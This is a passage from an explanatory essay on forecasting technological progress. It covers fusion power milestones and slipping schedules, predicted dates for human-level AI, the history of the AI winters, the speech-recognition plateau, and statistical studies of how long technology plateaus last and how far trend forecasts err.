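Here a is the share of the plant's heat that it turns into electricity, b is the share of the electricity used for heating that arrives as laser light or other heating power, and Q is the gain over that heating power. If a is 40% and b is 50%, which is plausible for a tokamak, a gain of 20 leaves about three units of electricity for sale for every unit used for heating. A laser that is 10% efficient needs a gain of about 100 for the same result. Wurzel and Hsu give 20 and 100 as the gains practical power plants will probably need. NIF's laser is so inefficient that it would need a gain of about 350 to break even on electricity, though its designers built it for weapons research.

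### A steep rise, then a gap

Wurzel and Hsu updated their collection of experimental results in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025). The table gives selected tokamak triple products in the same units as above.

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 0.02 |
| 1976 | PLT, United States | 3.2 |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 120 |
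| 1991 | JET, Europe | 610 |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 790 |
| 2021 | JET | 220 |
| 2023 | JET | 140 |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER, international | 7,400 |

The record rose about 40,000-fold in 26 years. It doubled about every 14 months until 1984, then about every four years until 1995. By August 2025 no tokamak had beaten TFTR's result, so by this measure tokamaks had plateaued for 30 years.

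The record is less impressive than it looks, because TFTR's plasma was 43 keV, about three times the ideal temperature. A plasma that hot needs a much higher triple product to break even, and TFTR released only 16% as much fusion power as it took in. JET reached a gain of 0.63 in 1997 without setting a triple-product record, and no tokamak had beaten that gain as of 2025.

JET's later experiments had other aims, including longer pulses and rehearsing for ITER. One pulse released 59 MJ in 2021, and another released 69 MJ in 2023. Each set a record for the energy from a single tokamak pulse, and their gains were 0.33 and 0.37. The 69 MJ is about 19 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in 16 hours.

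Laser fusion advanced rapidly during the tokamak plateau. The ratio of fusion energy to laser energy at NIF was about 0.01 in 2013 and 0.03 in 2017. It rose to 0.69 in August 2021, passed 1 in December 2022 with 1.5, and reached 4.13 in April 2025. When Wurzel and Hsu wrote, the laboratory had announced its post-2022 results but had not yet published the details in a peer-reviewed journal.

Anyone who followed only the triple product would have missed this. NIF's 2021 shot had a slightly lower triple product than its best shot of 2017, but about 22 times the gain. Once the fuel ignites, it blows itself apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time in the formula. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stop using the triple product for NIF after that shot.

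### The forecasts

The US government's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (ERDA, 1976) gave dates for a demonstration reactor at five levels of effort. Costs are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until the reactor starts.

| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research only | perhaps never | – |
| Moderate growth | early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
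| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum | around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Going faster would cost less in total, up to a point, because the programme would have fewer years of running costs. But the aggressive plan required the annual budget to rise from $410 million in 1978 to $755 million in 1982.

The date depended on experimental results as well as funding. At the aggressive level, unusually good results would bring the reactor forward to 1995, and disappointing ones would delay it to 2005. If the physics went badly, ERDA would reconsider the programme, and it gave no date for that case.

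Funding fell short of what the faster plans required. By 1990 the United States had spent a total of about $11 billion on fusion, in 1990 dollars, less than a third of the $36 billion that the 1976 estimates implied for the whole route to a demonstration reactor. A US advisory committee, FPAC (1990), then proposed a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial plant by 2040, again on condition that funding rose immediately. The demonstration plant was now 35 years away, compared with 22 years under the aggressive 1976 plan.

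Seven partners are building ITER, a giant tokamak, in France. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected it to produce its first plasma in 2016. The date it starts running on deuterium and tritium is more important.

| Schedule from | Deuterium–tritium operation | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2027 | 17 |
| 2016 | 2035 | 19 |
| 2024 | 2039 | 15 |

ITER will not generate electricity even then. A demonstration plant would come later.

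Private companies promise earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, first planned to run its SPARC tokamak in 2025, but by that year it had moved the target to 2027. Stronger magnets should let SPARC get results close to ITER's despite being much smaller. Helion, another American company, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity starting in 2028.

Public data suggest these companies have a long way to go. The best triple product from a private machine in Wurzel and Hsu's tables is 6.3, from Tokamak Energy's ST40 in 2022, less than a hundredth of TFTR's. Many companies have chosen less proven designs because they expect them to be cheaper to build. A lower cost could matter a great deal, since a reactor that works may still be too expensive, as American utilities found with fission.

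### Is fusion always 30 years away?

According to an old joke, fusion is 30 years away and always will be, which means the predicted date moves a year later every year. Turchi (2022), who looks back on 60 years in the field in *Fusion power's future*, recalls that the reactor was 10 years away when the research was 10 years old, and 20 years away when it was 20 years old. On that pattern, the date moves two years later every year.

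In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the joke that fusion is always decades away, using 45 publications from 1986 to 2022. They fitted separate curves to the publications' estimates of the years remaining until a first plant supplied the grid and until fusion power became commercial. Adding the paper's figures for the first plant to the year of each estimate gives the predicted dates.

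| Year | Wait for a first plant | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19 years | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28 years | 2031 |
| 2013 | 28 years | 2041 |
| 2023 | 18 years | 2041 |

The predicted date for fusion power slipped by nearly 30 years between 1993 and 2013, then stopped moving. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke about fusion always being decades away is wrong and that progress is speeding up.

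Their data can't support that much confidence. At least a dozen of the 45 publications only repeat the joke, and the search terms included phrases such as "always years", which made these easier to find. One book rejects the idea that fusion is always 50 years away, but the analysis counts this as a forecast of 50 years. The figure for 1993 depends heavily on a single statement from 1989, the only one about a first plant before 2000. With straight lines instead of curves, the waits shorten by 2.5 years per decade for a first plant and 4.3 for commercial power, but neither trend is statistically significant.

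The study shows that published estimates of the wait for fusion have ranged from about 10 years to more than 80, so it is wrong to say that fusion is "always 30 years away." The study is much weaker evidence that fusion is now getting closer on schedule.

### Too little money or too hard a problem?

Supporters of fusion often blame the missed dates on funding, and the 1976 plan gives them a good argument. The planners said a programme of basic research at a fixed budget might never produce a reactor, and the United States spent far less than the faster plans required. Lack of money also helps explain the tokamak plateau. TFTR closed in 1997, and governments took decades to build anything much larger than JET.

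But dates also slipped on projects that were funded. NIF's managers expected ignition by 2012, three years after the laser was finished. In 2013 its best shots released about a hundredth of the laser's energy, and the facility needed nearly another decade to break even. The laser worked, but the fuel did not behave as the computer models had predicted.

The 1976 plan was also optimistic about construction times. It assumed that the United States would finish three generations of large tokamak in 1985, 1991 and 1998, starting each when it completed the one before. ITER alone will take more than 30 years from the signing of its agreement to full operation, partly because seven partners share the work and the decisions. In 1979 the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, warned that fusion was still basic research and that scientists might not yet have identified all the problems.

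Underfunding is therefore enough to explain why nobody met the 1976 dates. Even with full funding, the American programme would probably have finished late, given the delays at NIF and ITER, but it would have discovered the remaining problems sooner.

### Predicted dates for human-level AI

People have been predicting human-level AI for about as long as they have been predicting fusion power. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a usable date. The most common forecast was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. The paper found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

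Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a misread spreadsheet. The column they had used to identify experts instead recorded how each prediction was made, including whether it relied on expert authority, so people such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong counted the predictions again by occupation.

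| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a lot, although each is small. Every group except "others" still shows a preference for 10 to 25 years, but nearly two-thirds of all predictions fall outside that range.

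Published predictions also overrepresent people who have something exciting to announce. In a survey from the early 1970s, most of the computer scientists who responded thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have counted the whole survey as one prediction. AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* found a similar gap in later data, where surveys mostly gave dates of 2040–2050 and the median individual prediction was in the 2030s.

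More recently, the predicted date has moved closer. In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the first general AI system about 50 years away. By early 2025 the median was around 2031, about six years away. Later that year it slipped to about 2033, but this delay was much smaller than the earlier shift toward the present.

### How to read a moving date

A predicted date depends on how far the technology still has to go and how fast people expect it to improve. If researchers discover a new obstacle or lose funding, forecasters will postpone the date, even if the technology improved that year. Tokamaks improved about 500-fold between 1974 and 1991, but in 1990 the official American date for a demonstration plant was 27 years later than the one in the aggressive 1976 plan.

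A predicted date can also stay the same during a plateau. If a forecaster expects a larger machine to raise the record in 2039, a flat record until then is no reason to change the forecast.

A forecast can be reasonable even if the predicted wait never gets shorter. Suppose a technology needs one decisive breakthrough, which has a 2.3% chance of happening each year regardless of earlier work. The median wait will stay at 30 years until the breakthrough happens. Some forecasts of human-level AI resemble this because they assume that researchers are missing an important idea and that nobody knows when they will find it.

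ITER's schedule is different because it describes a sequence of construction and testing, so the wait for full operation should shrink as its managers finish each step. In the 14 years from 2010 to 2024, it shrank by two years. These repeated slips are good evidence that the schedules were too optimistic, and a reason to expect full operation later than 2039.

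## The AI winters: when funding falls after missed promises

AI researchers have twice lost much of their funding after failing to deliver what they had promised. The usual dates for these AI winters are the mid-1970s and the late 1980s to early 1990s, though they vary by country and by what people count as a winter.

### Machine translation loses its funding

In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating Russian sentences into English. They had chosen the sentences in advance, and the results read well. American defence and intelligence agencies wanted to read Soviet science, so they and the National Science Foundation paid for a decade of further work.

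In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up an advisory committee, ALPAC. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) describes a test of how well people could read Russian scientific papers in machine translation. The table compares the results for machine and human translations.

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
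| Physics, corrected by an editor | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw machine output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected by an editor | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The economic case for machine translation was weaker still. The US Air Force's machine translations, which editors had to correct, took 109 days on average, while outside translators usually took 65 days, or slightly more for long documents. About 500 translators were looking for work, and the government employment service in Washington had no requests for a full-time one. ALPAC concluded that there was no prospect of useful machine translation and no urgent need for it.

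The committee's chairman also recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, up from the $2 million a year the agencies had been spending on translation and related work. But the verdict on translation had far more influence. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that it ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years.

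The decline had started before the report. Projects at Harvard and two other universities had already ended, and Georgetown had received no money since 1963. Hutchins also objects that ALPAC compared translations of ordinary scientific text with the hand-picked sentences of 1954. The comparison was unfair to the newer systems, but it shows that the original demonstration was weak evidence of how well machines could translate ordinary text.

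### Perceptrons, Congress and the Lighthill report

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had meanwhile been promoting the perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks. A perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after each mistake. According to *Is an ‘AI winter’ coming?* (Kahn, 2025), Rosenblatt told the New York Times in 1958 that perceptrons would soon recognise people and call out their names.

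In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that a single-layer perceptron cannot learn some very simple rules, such as switching on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the inputs have weights a and b, and the perceptron switches on when the weights of the active inputs add up to more than a threshold t. Each input alone must switch it on, so a > t and b > t. It must stay off with no input, so t cannot be negative, and with both inputs, so a + b ≤ t. But the first two conditions make a + b greater than 2t, which is at least t, so no weights can satisfy all four.

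A middle layer solves the problem, because one of its units can detect when both inputs are on and cancel the output. But in 1969 nobody had a good way to train middle layers. Many people took the proof to apply to neural networks in general, and Kahn reports that US government funding for them largely ended.

Minsky favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. Symbolic AI was also about to lose funding. In 1969 Congress had told the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, to support work with clear military uses, which much AI research lacked.

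In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside AI, to review the field. His two-month survey appeared with comments from other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill found respectable progress in automation and in computer models of the brain, though less than researchers had hoped for. He was much harsher about general-purpose robots, which were supposed to connect those two areas.

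His main technical criticism was that AI researchers had overlooked the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses between ten options at each step has 100 possible two-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. Programs therefore solved small puzzles but failed on larger problems unless people supplied a lot of knowledge about the subject.

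The review was less independent than it appeared. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) found from Lighthill's papers that the council had given him a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) suggests that the council was worried about costs. Researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for an American computer at the time.

Lighthill's report damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade. Some research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme did not come until September 1982. Kahn, who gives no annual figures, writes that American funders also took note of the report and that by 1974 their spending on AI was a fraction of its 1960s level.

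### Expert systems and the second winter

Funding returned in the early 1980s with expert systems. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules, and a separate program applies the rules to each new case. One well-known example, R1, worked out which parts a customer's minicomputer needed.

American companies were spending more than $1 billion a year on expert systems by 1985, and at the height of the boom nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 said they had deployed them. Japan's government started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent roughly $400 million over ten years on computers designed for logical reasoning. DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, which cost about $1 billion over a decade, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history. That total includes chips and computers as well as AI research. Kahn puts the programme's support for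 university AI projects at over $100 million.

*A History of AI* recounts that the computer scientist Drew McDermott opened a 1984 conference session called "The Dark Ages of AI" by describing a widespread worry that high expectations would end in disaster.

Companies gradually found that expert systems were expensive to build and maintain. They gave unreliable answers in cases their rules did not quite cover, and engineers could never write a rule for every exception. Even some systems that worked made little difference to productivity. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, notes that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that diagnosed illnesses did not save doctors much work.

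The market for Lisp machines collapsed for a different reason. These were workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. By 1987 ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun could do the same work for much less money. These companies had far more customers, and the small Lisp machine companies could not keep up. Kahn says the market disappeared within a year, and many investors lost their money because general-purpose computers were improving quickly.

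Also in 1987, Jack Schwartz took charge of computing research at DARPA and slashed funding for AI, especially expert systems. Japan's project ended in 1992. Its engineers had built working parallel computers, but few people outside the project used them, partly because ordinary computers had become much better.

Expert systems disappeared more slowly than the funding. Senator counted the word "expert" in the titles of 21 of 73 papers from 1989 to 1991, and 16 of 86 from 1992 to 1996, at an annual conference on AI applications already in use. Database companies also built rule-processing into their ordinary products, where few customers would have thought of it as AI. Most of the leading expert-system companies survived until at least the late 1990s.

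### How widespread were the winters?

The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023) that AI as a field kept growing through the 1970s. According to his lecture slides, membership of SIGART, the AI group of the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. That is about 23% a year, during what should have been the worst of the winter. Textbooks appeared, and universities added AI to their computer science courses.

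Haigh argues that the funding cuts mainly hurt a few elite laboratories. According to TWiT's summary of an interview with him, MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon lost easy government money, while AI research spread to more countries. The people at those laboratories were also the field's most prominent voices, which may explain why their experience became the standard story.

Membership figures are good evidence against the idea that people abandoned AI in the 1970s. But they don't measure how much money each researcher had, and a group can grow while its members compete for smaller grants. Haigh does accept the second winter, and calls it "the real AI Winter".

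The dates of a winter depend heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Decline | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| US funding for machine translation | by 1966 | about twenty years later |
| Confidence in AI among British funders | 1973 | from 1982 |
| US government funding for AI | by 1974 | early 1980s |
| SIGART membership | none from 1973 to 1978 | – |
| Market for Lisp machines | 1987 | never |
| Interest in neural networks | around 1990 | mid-2000s |

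Khlyustova, in *From the Magnetic Drum to the Babylonian Fish*, says that the pessimism about machine translation after ALPAC affected mainly the United States. The European Commission adopted the Systran translation system in 1976. Its developer, Peter Toma, had worked on one of the systems whose output ALPAC printed as an example of bad translation.

Popular charts of AI history give different dates again. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) combin​es 16 such charts and finds that they generally show a winter from 1995 to 2010. Yet in the second half of that period, many researchers were working on the Semantic Web, a plan to describe web pages in a form that software could reason about. The charts leave it out, probably because computer scientists classify it as web research rather than AI. The charts show how the people who drew them remember the field, so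 they are poor evidence of how long a funding decline lasts.

### What kept improving

Computers kept getting faster throughout both winters, so a program that was too slow on one generation of machines might be practical on the next.

Chess programs benefited directly. In 1967 the best ones played like amateurs, but Belle reached master level in 1983. Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon built Deep Thought, which was playing at grandmaster strength by 1988, just as the second winter was setting in. Its developers then moved to IBM, and their later machine, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

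Lighthill's combinatorial explosion applied to chess too, because a typical position has about 35 legal moves. But programmers had found a way to skip moves that could not affect the final choice. At best, this cut the effective number of options at each step from 35 to about 6. A computer a thousand times faster could then look almost four moves further ahead, instead of two. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, which was enough to win, although the number of positions still grew exponentially with search depth.

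Progress with some approaches did level off. Rule-based translation remained poor on unrestricted text, and adding rules to an expert system brought smaller and smaller gains as the remaining exceptions became rarer. Researchers increasingly turned to statistical methods, in which a program estimates probabilities from examples instead of following rules written by an expert.

### Speech recognition: a plateau outside the winters

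Speech recognition offers a better test of whether money and performance move together, because researchers have used the same basic measure for decades. The word error rate is:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaces with a different word, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and the system writes "a cat sat on mat", it has made one substitution and one deletion in six words, an error rate of 33%.

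Lighthill had written that speech recognition worked only with a very limited vocabulary. Three years later, a Carnegie Mellon system called Harpy could recognise 1,011 words and met the accuracy target that DARPA had set in 1971. Despite this success, DARPA did not fund a follow-on programme. Harpy was still far from understanding ordinary conversation, because it could handle only sentences that fitted a restricted grammar.

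The table shows IBM's published error rates on telephone conversations, mostly from a collection of recordings called Switchboard. The test recordings changed over the years, so only the large differences mean much.

| Year | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% |
| 2004 | 15.2% |
| 2015 | 8.0% |
| 2017 | 5.5% |

Speech recognition errors fell by about 11% a year between 1995 and 2004. The systems of that period cut speech into slices of about a hundredth of a second. They used statistical models called Gaussian mixtures to estimate which sound each slice contained, and a second model then found the most probable sequence of words. Researchers improved these systems with more recordings and better ways of adapting to each speaker.

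Progress then stalled until about 2011. The technology writer Robert Fortner wrote in 2010 that accuracy had "flat-lined" in 2001, but IBM's results suggest that the plateau began a few years later. In the mid-2000s, DARPA ended the research programme behind the conversational tests, so part of the plateau may reflect less effort and testing.

In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network with several middle layers. Using the same 309 hours of training recordings, they cut the error rate on Switchboard from 27.4% to 18.5%. A conventional system needed about 2,000 hours to do as well. Both of Microsoft's figures are higher than IBM's 2004 result because the researchers used a simpler set-up for the comparison.

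Other laboratories soon confirmed the improvement, and by 2016 Microsoft claimed to match professional transcribers, with an error rate of about 6%. IBM thought the claim was premature and measured the human error rate at 5.1%.

The speech plateau therefore lasted seven to ten years, depending on when it began, and ended when researchers replaced one component with a different method. It did not coincide with either funding winter. Error rates fell quickly in the late 1990s, which many of the charts show as a winter, and stalled in the 2000s, when internet companies were hiring people who knew machine learning.

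### Why neural networks had to wait

The method that ended the speech plateau was decades old. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train a neural network's middle layers with backpropagation. The computer compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. This solved the training problem that had held back multilayer perceptrons since the 1960s.

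Neural networks could soon read handwriting on cheques, but the boom was short. Researchers had too few examples for most tasks, and training took too long on the computers of the time. Rival statistical methods needed fewer examples and less training time. Kahn counts the years that followed as a third AI winter.

The best-known demonstration that this had changed came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each system could make five guesses per photograph. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

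The contest supplied about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training. Nobody could have collected such a set in 1986, because the photographs came from the web.

Krizhevsky trained the network on two graphics processors, which could do many of its calculations at once. Kahn traces the use of such chips for neural networks to experiments at the University of Maryland and then Microsoft from 2004. Training took five to six days. If computing power had doubled every two years since 1988, the same training would have taken more than 60 years on comparable equipment from that year.

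Training methods had also improved. Earlier networks used units whose response flattened out at both ends, so the error signal shrank by at least a factor of four at each layer, unless large weights made up for it. Over eight layers, as in AlexNet, less than 1/65,000 of the signal would remain. AlexNet's units let the signal through unchanged when active. The team also switched off half the units in some layers at random during training, which made the network less likely to memorise its examples.

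Many researchers had judged neural networks by what they could do with the data and computers of the late 1980s. That was a reasonable way to choose a project for the next few years, but it gave little indication of how far the method could go. The few groups that kept working on neural networks while interest was low already had the expertise when more data and faster computers became available.

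### The expert-systems boom and the language-model boom

Senator compares the 1980s boom with the current boom in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In both, one technique dominated research, companies invested heavily before they understood its limits, and users needed special hardware. He also sees language models as another way of capturing human knowledge.

| | Expert systems | Language models |
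|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Rules that engineers wrote after interviewing experts | Text from the internet |
| Corporate spending | about $1 billion in 1985 | over $252 billion in 2024, for all AI |
| Hardware | Small production runs, mainly for research laboratories | Chips from some of the world's richest companies |
| Papers at the AAAI research conference with the technique in the title | 8 in 1980, 9 in 1982 | 2 in 2023, 72 in 2024, 264 in 2025 |

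The paper counts exaggerate the difference, because the conference has grown enormously. It received almost 29,000 submissions for 2026, according to *Computing Is Indeed a Discipline in Crisis* in Communications of the ACM. The counts still show how quickly research attention has shifted.

Senator describes three ways the current boom could end. In "disillusionment", the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, investors leave, and researchers avoid the term AI in their grant proposals. In "realism", enthusiasm fades gradually, and language models become one component among many in larger systems. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did after the hype of the late 1990s.

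He thinks enthusiasm will most likely decline gradually, and hopes it does, but gives no probabilities or dates. He also warns that companies racing to release products could cause a disaster, which might lead to strict regulation and a loss of research funding.

The comparison is more useful for thinking about investment than about capability. Senator, who wrote soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, sets aside the question of whether language models can reason or stop making things up. Expert systems stalled largely because people had to write and maintain every rule. Language models avoid that bottleneck because they learn from text, but businesses still have to fit them into existing software and check unreliable answers.

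Kahn points out that governments paid for most early AI research, while private investors pay for most of it now. So if one agency changed its mind, the damage would be smaller than in the 1970s. But he also sees a possible parallel with the Lisp machines. If small models running on cheap hardware can do most of what customers want, the owners of giant data centres could lose a lot of money. AI would then suffer a financial crash because it had become cheaper to run, even if its capabilities were still improving.

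## How long plateaus last and what ends them

Progress in speech recognition stopped for seven to ten years, while airliners have cruised at about the same speed for more than sixty. Such different durations give a forecaster little idea of how long the next plateau might last.

For *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, took 11 data series from an older book on innovation and from its own research into sudden technological jumps. The paper's main author, Jeffrey Heninger, looked in these series for places where progress visibly stopped.

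| Measure | Years covered | Start of each plateau (length in years) |
|---|---|---|
| Average fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1920–1970 | 1940 (30) |
| Average pulling force of locomotives | 1904–1967 | 1955 (10) |
| Average efficiency of steam power plants | 1920–1970 | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10) |
| Highest altitude reached by people | 1920–2023 | 1935 (16), 1970 (53) |
| Land speed record | 1898–1997 | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) |
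| Tallest structure | 1950–2020 | 1963 (46) |
| Highest temperature of a superconductor | 1910–2020 | 1988 (27) |
| Highest particle accelerator energy | 1930–2010 | 1935 (5), 1960 (20) |
| Most intense artificial light | 1936–2010 | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
| Capacity times distance of optical fibre | 1975–2000 | 1985 (5) |
| Longest bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937 (45) |

The series contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20 years. They also contain 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21 years. Two of these plateaus, both in particle accelerators, were slowdowns in which the record kept rising, but more slowly. Excluding them raises the average plateau to 22 years.

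AI Impacts publishes only those ranges and averages. The following figures are simple arithmetic on its list:

- The median plateau lasted 18 years, and 14 of the 18 lasted more than five.
- The 14 plateaus that passed the five-year mark went on for another 20 years on average. The 12 that passed the ten-year mark went on for another 18. In this list, the age of a plateau says almost nothing about how much longer it will last.
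- Twenty-three periods of progress averaging 20 years make about 460 years of progress. Eighteen plateaus began in that time, or about 4% a year.
- At that rate, the chance that a plateau begins within five years is 1 − (1 − 0.039)⁵, or about 18%.

A long plateau can follow fast progress. Lasers raised the maximum intensity of artificial light ten-billion-fold in 16 years, doubling it about every six months, but the record then went unbroken for 19 years.

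### Why 18% is not a forecast for AI

Heninger picked the plateaus by eye, so someone else might mark different ones. The series are also not a random sample of technologies. A collection of examples of progress stopping leaves out technologies whose progress never stopped, and research into sudden jumps tends to include measures that were flat before the jump. Both biases would make plateaus look more common than they are.

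Other problems bias the figures the opposite way. The shortest plateau on the list lasted five years, so the list leaves out brief pauses. Adding them would raise the number of plateaus and lower their average length. At least three plateaus (tractors, steam plants and human altitude) were still going when the data ended, so they probably lasted longer than recorded.

The 18 cases are also not independent. Seven began between 1935 and 1943, and AI Impacts notes that the Second World War changed research priorities, so the war may account for several of them.

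These measures differ greatly from those used for AI. They are physical quantities, and many depend on a few expensive objects. A new bridge record requires someone who needs to cross an unusually wide stretch of water and can pay for it, so a decade without a record may mean only that nobody had both the need and the money. AI developers, by contrast, release new systems several times a year and compare them on tests that have no natural unit. Three of the series also track the average machine in use, which can stay the same while the best new machine improves.

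Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, give a better idea of the missing short pauses. They followed 25 technologies, such as lamps and computer displays, for a combined 804 years. Their "Step And Wait" model assumes that performance stays flat, jumps, then stays flat again. The model predicted later performance better than the traditional methods they tested, including an exponential trend and three kinds of S-curve.

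AIwire (2013) reports that the average wait for an improvement was 3.6 years for LED lamps and almost 20 for incandescent bulbs. Most LED pauses would be too short for the AI Impacts list, but a forecaster in the middle of one would have seen two or three years without improvement. For incandescent bulbs, even a decade without improvement was normal.

### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how far off simple trend forecasts have been for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. Starting from a point in the past, they extended the average yearly change over the previous five years and compared the result with actual costs. They did this more than 6,000 times, for forecasts of up to 20 years.

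Their model treats the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by its usual percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The expected squared error of a forecast is:

E² = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of one year's shock, m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used, and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, and it eventually becomes the larger of the two because a small error in the yearly rate adds up over every year of the forecast.

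The table gives the typical error, E, as a multiple of one year's shock.

| Years ahead | Using 5 past changes | Using 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a correction for that pattern. They also found that faster-improving technologies are harder to predict. In forecasts beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied, though they had much less data at that range.

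Their main example was solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. The same calculation for five years ahead gives about 14%. A healthy technology that is not near any known limit therefore has about a one in seven chance of no net improvement over five years, purely through bad luck.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs were not clearly falling. The study's forecast errors therefore measure how much a falling cost varies around its trend. They are less useful for estimating how often a technology stops improving altogether, and probably make that look rarer than it is. The price of coal, for example, has shown no long-term trend in 150 years.

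Forecasting costs from production instead of time does not avoid these errors. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total quantity ever produced doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on this law with forecasts based on time. In the vast majority of cases, both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

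### Why the ceiling stays hidden

Forecasters who expect a plateau often fit an S-curve, because a straight trend has no ceiling. They have to estimate both the curve's steepness and its ceiling, so two very different curves can fit the same early data.

In the example below, both technologies start at 1. Technology A has a ceiling of 50 and a steepness k of 0.41 per year. Technology B has a ceiling of 500 and a k of 0.39.

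| Year | A (ceiling 50) | B (ceiling 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| 8 | 18 | 22 |
| 10 | 28 | 45 |
| 15 | 45 | 205 |
| 20 | 49 | 415 |

Someone with data up to year 4 would have no reason to prefer either curve, and A is slightly ahead at that point. By year 20, B is more than eight times as high as A.

In the logistic formula, the growth rate at any moment equals k × (1 − P/L), where P is the current value, L is the ceiling, and k is the continuous growth rate when P is near zero. The ceiling affects growth only through the fraction P/L, so it has little effect early on. If k is 0.4 per year, growth starts at about 49% a year and has slowed only to about 43% when the technology reaches a tenth of its ceiling.

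Real data are too noisy to reveal such a small change. In Farmer and Lafond's sample, a technology improving that quickly would typically have yearly shocks of about 30%. Even if its growth rate were constant, five years of data would only narrow the estimate to between 30% and 70%. When the technology reaches half its ceiling, growth has dropped to about 22%, and the slowdown starts to show.

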